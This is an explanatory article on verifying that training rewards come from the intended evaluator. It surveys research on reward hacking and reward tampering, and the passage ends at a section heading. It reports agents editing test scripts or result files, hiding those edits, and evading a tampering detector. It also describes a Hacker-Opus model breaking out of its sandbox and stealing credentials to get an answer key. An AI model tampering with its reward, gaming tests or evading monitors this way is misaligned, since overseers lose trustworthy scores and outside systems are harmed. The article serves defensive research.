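# Authenticating evaluator outputs in AI self-improvement and research loops

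## What it means for a reward to come from the intended evaluator

Authenticating an evaluator's output means confirming, before a developer uses a score to train or select an AI system, that the score came from the evaluator the developer chose, that it belongs to the work it is attached to, and that nothing changed it on the way. Developers now improve many AI systems by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and building on those that scored well. Software does most of the scoring, often on the same machines where the AI system runs commands and edits files, so the training step can receive a score that the chosen evaluator did not give to that attempt. The score may have come from a modified copy of the evaluator or from an earlier run, or a script may have misread a valid result.

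Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, is assigned task 17, which is to fix a bug in a software library. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The evaluator, a test program, then runs ten hidden tests on the patched library. Four pass, so it returns a verdict of 0.4. The harness is the software that runs the agent, sends its patch to the evaluator and collects the verdict. This harness keeps patches that score at least 0.5, so it discards this one.

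Real evaluations look much like this. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that check that the fix hasn't broken the rest of the code, and that the model sees none of them. SWE-bench gives no partial credit, though, so a patch has to pass every test.

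The effect of a score depends on the loop. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model, making the actions behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring attempts less likely. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a loop for self-improving agents that instead proposes changes to the agent's own program, runs the changed variants on tasks, evaluates them and retains the selected one. Even if the model's weights don't change, a false score still affects later versions, because they inherit whatever the loop retained. AI research loops often work the same way. An agent edits a training script, trains a model and keeps the edit if a test metric improves.

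The evaluator can be a test program, a reward model, a general-purpose language model that judges answers against a written rubric, or a person. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is, usually from human preferences. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) compare several of these evaluators as sources of reward for coding agents. They find that tests take few resources to run and are fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are hard to fool but far too slow for training.

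### From the patch to the reward

The reward path consists of the steps between the agent's work and the number used to update or select the agent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for monitoring agent evaluations, divides it into set-up, the agent's work, handoff, scoring, collection of the score, and release of results. A different number can replace 0.4 at any of these stages.

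During set-up, the harness builds a clean environment, copies in the library and installs what the tests need. If the environment still contains yesterday's result file for task 17, and today's evaluator crashes before writing a new one, the harness will read the old one. Set-up can also fail when no old files remain. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), an analysis of eight coding agents on SWE-bench, identified a task that all eight failed because the platform could not set up the test cases.

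An agent can change anything it can write to, including the evaluator if it is in the same workspace. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) set up this situation for machine-learning research tasks in *RewardHackingAgents*. They asked agents to improve a metric and never suggested cheating, yet in about half of the episodes the agent changed the evaluation script or the way it reported the metric. That figure counts every such edit, whatever its purpose, and comes from two open models, one of them very small. Scoring with a pristine copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace stopped the edits from affecting the result.

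Handoff is the point where a declared set of files, here the patch, passes to the evaluator. Declared files can still do harm, since a patch is code and the evaluator runs it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case from Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer, in which the submitted source switched off the check that the score relied on. An isolated evaluator rebuilt the project as instructed and awarded full marks. Handoff can also give the right evaluator material that the developer did not mean it to see. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) to the reward function during Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

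The agent's code may run alongside the evaluator's during scoring, and a poorly written evaluator will accept a printed line that looks like a passing test. A harness that records an evaluator's timeout as a pass turns a score of 0.4 into 1.0 without any forgery. Well-built harnesses therefore fail closed, treating a crash, a timeout or missing evidence as no success. An agent may even get onto the machine that does the scoring, as happened through an environment flaw in an early version of a task in *Incident-Arena* (2026).

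A score can be corrupted when the harness reads the evaluator's log and records a number. *UTBoost* (2025) reported that the script reading SWE-bench's logs had missed many test cases. With a corrected script, 79 patches that had counted as passes in one version of the benchmark, and 64 in another, proved to be wrong. *Beyond Final Code* describes the opposite error on a task where every agent passed every test but the platform marked them all as failures. Deliberate tampering at this step can take very little code. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two edited lines, hidden among useful changes to an agent's harness, overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

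Finally, the score goes back to the training algorithm or the selection rule. Training runs score thousands of attempts in parallel, and a bookkeeping error can assign one patch's 0.4 to another. The agent may also see logs or scores from its attempts. This feedback doesn't change the current score, but with enough of it, an agent can work out what the hidden tests contain and raise later scores without fixing anything.

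### Four questions about a verdict

Before the harness acts on the 0.4, it needs an answer to each of these:

- Who gave the verdict? It should be the intended evaluator in the intended version. An edited test program under the old file name is a different evaluator.
- Which work is it about? A genuine 0.9 for somebody else's patch is worthless as evidence about this one.
- In which run? The agent may have submitted an identical patch last week, when the tests or the installed packages were different.
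- Was it altered between the evaluator and the point of use?

Authentication here means answering these four questions. Each must be answered separately. For example, a harness that checks only the sender will accept an old verdict as readily as a new one. Wang and colleagues make similar distinctions in their classification of tampering. They require a result to be tied to its correct producer, variant, run, source and version, and separately require the record to match the result it represents. A cryptographic signature can bind these facts together, provided the agent cannot access the signing key.

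Many pipelines alter the evaluator's verdict on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a model looks at the final screenshot and predicts whether the agent completed its task. The training code then corrects that prediction for the model's measured rates of false positives and false negatives, and updates the agent on the corrected value. This correction is legitimate even though the reward differs from the evaluator's output. Authentication has to rule out changes that the developer never declared.

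The first question is difficult because it can be unclear what counts as part of the evaluator. In the Lean case, the right program ran on the right submission in the right run, and nobody changed the score afterwards. But the agent had changed the program's settings, so the verdict is authentic only if those settings are not part of the evaluator. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, ask developers to report the evaluator's version and filtering rules along with any claim that an answer is correct. The same details are needed to define "the intended evaluator".

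Reward integrity is a related but broader term. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) uses it for a reward given only for what the agent did, with every requirement of the task checked against evidence the agent cannot write. Those requirements include rules about how the agent worked, such as which files it could open, and even an authentic test score may contain no information about whether the agent followed them.

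### When an authentic verdict is wrong

Whether the verdict is correct is a fifth question, separate from the other four. Suppose the patch for task 17 repairs the bug, but six of the ten tests fail because they call a helper function by a name that the bug report never mentions and the agent could not have guessed. The evaluator returns 0.4, and the harness receives that score. The verdict is authentic, but it causes the harness to discard a good patch.

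Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. With the evaluator's verdict placed between the two, the total error splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{observed}} - R_{\text{intended}} = (R_{\text{observed}} - V) + (V - R_{\text{intended}})$$

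Here $V$ is the verdict as the intended evaluator issued it (leaving aside declared corrections like the one above). Authentication drives the first bracket to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Without authentication, the two can offset each other. If the good patch deserved 1.0, the evaluator gave 0.4 and a forger wrote 0.9, the errors are +0.5 and −0.6, and the forged number is closer to the truth than the authentic one. It is closer only by luck, since the same forger would have written 0.9 for a useless patch.

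OpenAI describes a SWE-bench problem whose tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before any test runs. Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting routine that mishandled missing values in its two inputs. An incorrect patch passed because the test only used data in which both inputs had missing values.

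OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests require details the prompt never specified, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark earlier in the year but later withdrew the recommendation.

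Even when evaluators are this unreliable, one reason to authenticate them is that repairing them depends on it. OpenAI's reviewers could trace failures to particular tests because they could assume those tests had produced the results. If the scores might equally have come from an altered script or a stale file, the reviewers could not have traced a strange result to any particular source. A bad test also stays the same from run to run until somebody fixes it, whereas an agent that can write its own score can choose a new one every time.

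### Who or what might change the number

The agent is the obvious party to suspect of tampering with the reward, since its training rewards it for whatever raises the score. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR thought the difference might arise because the model could see the entire scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. Zheng and colleagues design their defences against the agent and any untrusted code it runs, and they assume the host machine and its operating system can be trusted.

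Many loops contain more than one agent, and another agent may influence the result by sharing the workspace, reviewing the patch or passing along advice. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats cheating as something one coding agent can pick up from another, and varies the agents' instructions from an open invitation to cheat to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs do so. Wherever the path leaves the developer's machines, an outside party could also change verdicts by controlling a package that the evaluator downloads or a remote service that hosts the judge.

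Often there is no adversary. Nobody attacked SWE-bench's log reader, and the leak of reasoning into Anthropic's reward function was a technical error. The harness acts on a wrong number whatever the cause, but the cause matters to the designer because a simple checksum will catch accidental corruption but not tampering by an agent that can recompute the checksum.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

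Reward hacking means getting a high score by any route other than doing the intended task. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an AI trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for passing checkpoints. Instead of finishing the race, the AI circled the checkpoints endlessly. The scoring code worked as written, and every point was authentic.

Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the process producing the reward, or what that process sees. In Anthropic's example, a model with access to its own training code edits its reward to always be a perfect 100, which the company compares to breaking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Everitt and colleagues, who analyse the incentive with causal diagrams, also limit the term to improper influence on the reward process and exclude gaming the reward function. On task 17, an agent that hard-codes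 the answers it expects the tests to check is reward hacking but not tampering, so its score passes all four questions. If the agent instead writes 0.9 into the result file, it is tampering, and the score fails the fourth question.

*The Verification Horizon* has figures for both kinds of behaviour. An automated review of one Qwen model's attempts at training tasks flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and tampering with the evaluation harness in 8.25%. It flagged fitting the code too closely to the visible tests in 30%. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time and those that tampered with the harness passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The lower rates may only reflect the model tampering when it was already stuck, and the Qwen Team had also hardened the environment beforehand. Attempts in which the model retrieved an existing solution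 passed 72% of the time. In those cases the intended evaluator could run on the submitted patch and report its result faithfully, so authentication would not have detected a problem.

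## Why an agent may gain by tampering with its reward

If an agent gets a higher reward by writing 0.9 into the result file for task 17 than by repairing the library, reinforcement learning will train it to write to the file. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a condition under which tampering is always the better choice. (Wireheading is an older word for an agent manipulating its own reward signal.) Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action is always available and always makes the observed reward 1, and that doing the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Then

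$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{task}) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

where $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as profitably as possible afterwards. An agent that tampers at every step collects the maximum every time. An agent that does the task even once gives up at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ on that step, and it can't earn this back, because no later step pays more than 1. Getting better at the task shrinks the gap without closing it. An agent that averages 0.95 still gains 0.05 by tampering.

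These assumptions are strong. Real tampering can fail, take effort or trigger a penalty, and any of these may make its expected reward lower than the reward for doing the task. The incentive does appear in practice, though. When Africa and Ting trained two small language models on grades the models gave themselves, both models inflated the grades.

### How a path in a diagram reveals an incentive

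Developers rarely know the numbers in that inequality, but they often know which parts of a pipeline can affect which others. Everitt and colleagues base their analysis of reward tampering on this kind of knowledge. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. Part of the diagram for task 17 would look like this:

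$$\text{command} \rightarrow \text{library} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

$$\text{command} \rightarrow \text{test program} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

The developer wants the agent to raise the score through the library, but an agent that maximises the score has no reason to prefer this to any other way of raising it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in such a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a directed path runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. Suppose the agent could choose how its action affects the test program while every other effect of the action stayed the same. Under the paper's definition, the agent has an incentive to control the test program if that choice would change the expected reward, whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

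One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making users more predictable. The designers can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then earns no reward, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions.

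An incentive requires a path in the diagram, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the score might not respond to that variable at all. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the system. For example, if the agent's environment and the evaluator share a package cache that nobody remembered, the diagram will be missing an arrow.

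An incentive is different from an intention. *Agent Incentives* is about whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons an agent chose its policy. A developer can therefore use a diagram of a pipeline to find a tampering incentive before any agent has acted on it, but can't conclude from the diagram that a particular agent is trying to tamper.

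### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. Reward-function tampering means improperly changing the program that turns information about the world into a reward, its output, or the feedback that trains it. On task 17, this includes editing the test program and overwriting the result file. Reward-input tampering leaves the program alone but changes how its input relates to the facts. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and it stops driving. The reward function processes this input correctly, but the input is false, so it gives a reward for an arrival that didn't happen.

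They illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function has one weight for diamonds and one for rocks, and the agent can flip each weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on a tile. At the start the weights wrongly favour rocks, but a visit to the user corrects them. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both weights to +1 and pushes every diamond and rock it can find into the goal area. In another version the weights are fixed, but the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It covers the whole view with fakes and walks to the goal area.

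Both definitions depend on what the designer intended. A user may legitimately update a reward function, and a robot changes its camera's input whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count such changes as tampering only when they break the conditions under which the designer expected the reward to be meaningful.

In the grid world, the agent and the reward function share one view of the environment, so an agent that falsifies this view also loses information it may need. Everitt and colleagues note that separate views remove this drawback and so strengthen the incentive to tamper. Coding pipelines usually have separate views. For example, the evaluator for task 17 receives a set of files, and an agent can falsify some of them while still knowing the library's exact state.

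### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy changes what the agent maximises. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ the reward it gives to the state of the world $S_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the sum on the left, and an agent that optimises its current reward function maximises the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

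The agent on the right predicts the future states its actions will lead to and judges them by its current reward function. If that function values a repaired library, the agent gives a low score to a future in which the library is still broken but an edited program prints 1.0.

However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force by then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current function, even against correction. In the grid world, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its future actions. This agent gains nothing by protecting or changing the function, so it doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. They leave the choice of design to the developer, who may care more about protecting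 the function from accidents or about being able to change it.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Both designs also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. The claim that an agent will only want to preserve its function further assumes that the function contains no information about how the world will develop. In practice, the agent has to judge predicted outcomes with its current function, which a loop that updates a model on whatever score arrives doesn't do.

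Another difficulty arises when the evaluator is a person whose preferences the agent can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment for this case and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. The simple rule of sticking to a person's present preferences isn't obviously right if the person later changes their mind for good reasons.

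Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward by treating the developer's intention as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Since falsifying the evidence wouldn't change the fact, such an agent has an incentive only to get better evidence, though it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify in advance how feedback relates to the intention, including feedback that the agent has corrupted, and an error in this specification can make the agent misread all its feedback. Alternatively, the agent can optimise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. This avoids the specification problem but requires the agent to predict what would have happened under that policy.

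None of these methods stops the agent from taping pictures to the lens. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider giving the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that it can withhold the reward if the agent taped up the pictures. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy. A designer who could write that function could program the policy directly. They also consider computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, so that an agent that knows the diamonds are fake earns nothing for them. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs accurately and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

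### When true and observed rewards cannot be told apart

The remedies above require a designer who knows how the reward might go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that has to learn without this knowledge. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent sees only an observed reward

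$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption in that state. In an uncorrupted state $C_s$ leaves the reward as it is, and in a state where the agent has hijacked the channel it might turn every reward into 1. The model also treats a bug or a misjudgement by the evaluator as corruption, so it doesn't separate altered verdicts from authentic but wrong ones.

If nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can learn reliably. Everitt and colleagues show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any agent can have. Regret is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best informed agent would have. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption reverses the change, so the agent sees the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves identically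 in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

Agents can fail almost as badly even when corruption is rare. The paper constructs environments with at most two corrupt states and many states with high true reward. One agent tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, its average regret can approach $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 for a hundred such states. The agent can't tell which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever looks best, which may be corrupt. An agent with the right goal can therefore still fail if all its evidence comes through a channel that might be corrupt.

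In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that shows a high reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in another. In their example, there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees 0 in A and 1 in B. Those could be the true rewards, but both could also be 0 (if B is corrupt) or 1 (if A is corrupt). With decoupled feedback, the agent can ask about both states from either one. If it is told "A is 0, B is 1" in both states, the answer must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt, and at most one is.

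More generally, an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places, where at most $q$ places are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a state, not on which state it observes.

A coding pipeline can score the patch again on a clean machine that the agent has never touched. This exposes a score that the agent forged in its own workspace, but it doesn't correct a bad test. A test that rejects a good patch will reject it on every machine, and a majority vote among a hundred copies of that test will give the same result.

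When an agent has no independent feedback, the 2017 paper suggests choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06. The guarantee depends on corrupt states being rare, which is doubtful for an agent that can write its own score at any time.

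### Decoupled approval, step by step

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply decoupling to actions instead of states. The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. Approval reaches the agent through a register, a place that stores the rating and that the agent may be able to alter. Each round of training then goes as follows:

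1. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and submits it to the supervisor as a question. Nobody executes this action.
3. The supervisor rates the action in question, and the agent reads the rating from the register, which the executed action may have corrupted.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the probability of the action in question according to the reading. It makes no adjustment for the executed action.

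The two draws may give the same action by chance, but a question about tampering is no more likely to come up in rounds where the agent tampers than in other rounds.

Suppose doing the task earns 0.6, and tampering has a true value of 0 but makes the register read 1. In ordinary learning, the agent gets feedback on the action it just took, so it sees 0.6 after doing the task and 1 after tampering. It prefers tampering by 0.4, which is the $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in Africa and Ting's inequality.

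With decoupling, let $p$ be the probability that the executed action tampers. The register then reads 1 whatever the question was, and otherwise it shows the true rating. The expected readings are

$$E[\text{reading for the task}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0.6$$

$$E[\text{reading for tampering}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0$$

and the task comes out ahead by $0.6(1-p)$. An agent that tampers in a tenth of rounds gets a lead of 0.54 for the task, so training moves it away from tampering. At $p = 0.9$ the lead is only 0.06, and at $p = 1$ it disappears, because the register always reads 1 and the agent learns nothing. The same thing happens if a single act of tampering leaves the register stuck at 1 for good.

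Uesato and colleagues prove their guarantee for a milder kind of corruption, in which tampering adds some amount to the reading. If it adds 1, the readings in ordinary learning are still 0.6 for the task and 1 for tampering. With decoupling, the addition raises the expected reading by $p$ for both questions, so the task keeps its full lead of 0.6. They show that the average training update is then the same as with uncorrupted ratings.

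### When the corruption depends on the question

Both of these cases assume that tampering affects the reading in the same way whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for questions about themselves. An agent might edit a review script so that it approves any proposal to edit the review script. In the worked case, such tampering makes the register read 1 for questions about tampering and leaves the reading for the task at 0.6.

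| Effect of tampering on the register | Expected reading for the task | Expected reading for tampering | Lead of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading becomes 1 | 0.6 + 0.4*p* | *p* | 0.6(1 − *p*) |
| Every reading rises by 1 | 0.6 + *p* | *p* | 0.6 |
| Only readings about tampering become 1 | 0.6 | *p* | 0.6 − *p* |

In the self-aggrandising case, doing the task beats tampering only while $p$ is below 0.6. An agent that rarely tampers will learn to tamper even less, and one that tampers in most rounds will learn to tamper every time. This fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that decoupled approval may still work when their assumption doesn't hold, as long as the agent is unlikely enough to choose self-aggrandising actions.

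They tested the method in a simulated 3D world that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes. The distance between two blocks in this world stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. The agent's task was to collect apples. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval without decoupling tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4, and one that learned with decoupling tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent whose feedback could not be corrupted also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

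Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from approval one step at a time, which gives the agent no reason to seek out chances to tamper later. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result will vary between tasks, because an approval-trained agent still tampers if it comes across an opportunity. The supervisor in these experiments was also unusually good because it was a neural network trained on the true rewards. Training against a tampering detector worked much worse. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

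Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also train agents one step at a time on an overseer's approval. They use influence diagrams to show that such an agent has no incentive to set up later reward hacks but still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. In one experiment, the task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. They computed the approval by letting a frozen copy of a model continue from the agent's action and scoring the result, a scheme they relate to decoupled approval. The agent learned to convey the nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and reward hacking returned.

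This is a serious limitation for coding agents, because a test program has to run a patch to rate it. The running patch can then affect its own rating, which removes the independence that decoupling relies on. Decoupled approval is better suited to a reviewer who judges a proposal by reading it, although it is hard to predict the consequences of an action that nobody has taken.

### Which paths authentication cuts

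Authentication acts on the arrows in the diagram and leaves the agent's objective unchanged. On task 17, a command can raise the score by changing the test program or the register, which here is the result file. A harness that checks which evaluator produced the verdict will reject a score from an edited test program, and a check for alterations will reject a score from an edited result file. If both checks work, neither edit can increase the reward, so the paths from action to reward function and from action to register no longer give the agent a reason to tamper.

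This holds only if the harness fails closed, counting any attempt with a rejected score as a failure. If it dropped those attempts from training instead, an agent could gain by corrupting the record of any attempt that was going badly.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. The agent would still gain by getting past them, whereas an agent that optimises its current reward function would not. Authentication has the practical advantage that developers can add it to an existing harness without changing how the agent learns.

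An agent can still gain reward by changing what the evaluator sees. In a grid world used by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera's view with a box and then pushes both boxes into the hole, collecting the reward twice. Every image from that camera could be validly signed, recent and unaltered, and still show the back of a box instead of the hole. An agent can similarly steer a language-model judge with text in its submission. A narrow handoff limits what the agent can show the evaluator, but it has to let through the work being scored.

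## What experiments show about models that seek or alter their reward

Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models tamper with their reward. A causal diagram can show that an agent would gain by tampering, but a model may never find the action that would increase its reward, or earlier training may have taught it to avoid such actions. Some researchers have trained models in settings that reward cheating and recorded how far the cheating spreads. Others have measured how often commercial models cheat without such training.

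### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a language model in a series of environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat than the last. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, which it could edit to raise its reward. They never trained it in that final environment, so any tampering there had to carry over from the milder cheating.

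The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the edit seven times. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If its true rate were 0.003%, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The curriculum therefore almost certainly made tampering more common, though it remained rare.

Anthropic then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. Rewarding the model for helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than a model that had never gone through the curriculum. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They drew no conclusion about the commercial models of the time.

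### Hacker-Opus

Anthropic's researchers studied the question again in August 2026 with a larger model and more realistic training tasks. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Claude Opus, one of the company's large commercial models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce if the company made no significant effort to prevent and detect reward hacking.

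Hacker-Opus, a model that learned to cheat in training, was willing to tamper with its own reward function in tests. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it also tried to hijack the grader. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests, so the reward hacking is a likely cause.

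During these actions, the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or achieve a high score. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or in which misconduct would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. Ordinary alignment tests therefore give little sign of a problem.

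The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment shows what a lot of reward hacking can do to a model, but not how much occurs in a normal run. Developers still have reason to care about tampering that looks harmless. If a training run lets the agent gain reward by editing the tests on task 17, it may produce a model that later attacks the harness.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

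A model that does what its developer intends and one that does what its evaluator rewards behave identically whenever the evaluator rewards what the developer intends. Their written reasoning doesn't always show which is which, because a model can act on its beliefs about the evaluator without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers change what a model believes about its evaluator, which they call the grader, and measure whether its behaviour follows. The more the behaviour follows those beliefs, the more "reward-seeking" they call the model.

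Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that present the preference as a fact. The procedure has four steps:

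1. Choose a feature $f$ of the model's output that has a clear opposite. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers $f$ and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
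4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often $f$ appears in their work.

The difference is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority's preference more often than the grader's.

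The documents need to describe two authorities who want opposite things, because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader's taste because it assumes users share it. Documents in which the grader and users want opposite things rule out this explanation.

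Percentage points are a poor unit for averaging over many features and tasks, because a feature that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by only five points. For averages, Højmark and colleagues use the gap in log-odds, where $R$ is the same rate with a small correction that keeps it away from 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

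To check the method, the researchers applied it to two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files, which is reward tampering. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

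Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader.

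### The gap grows during training

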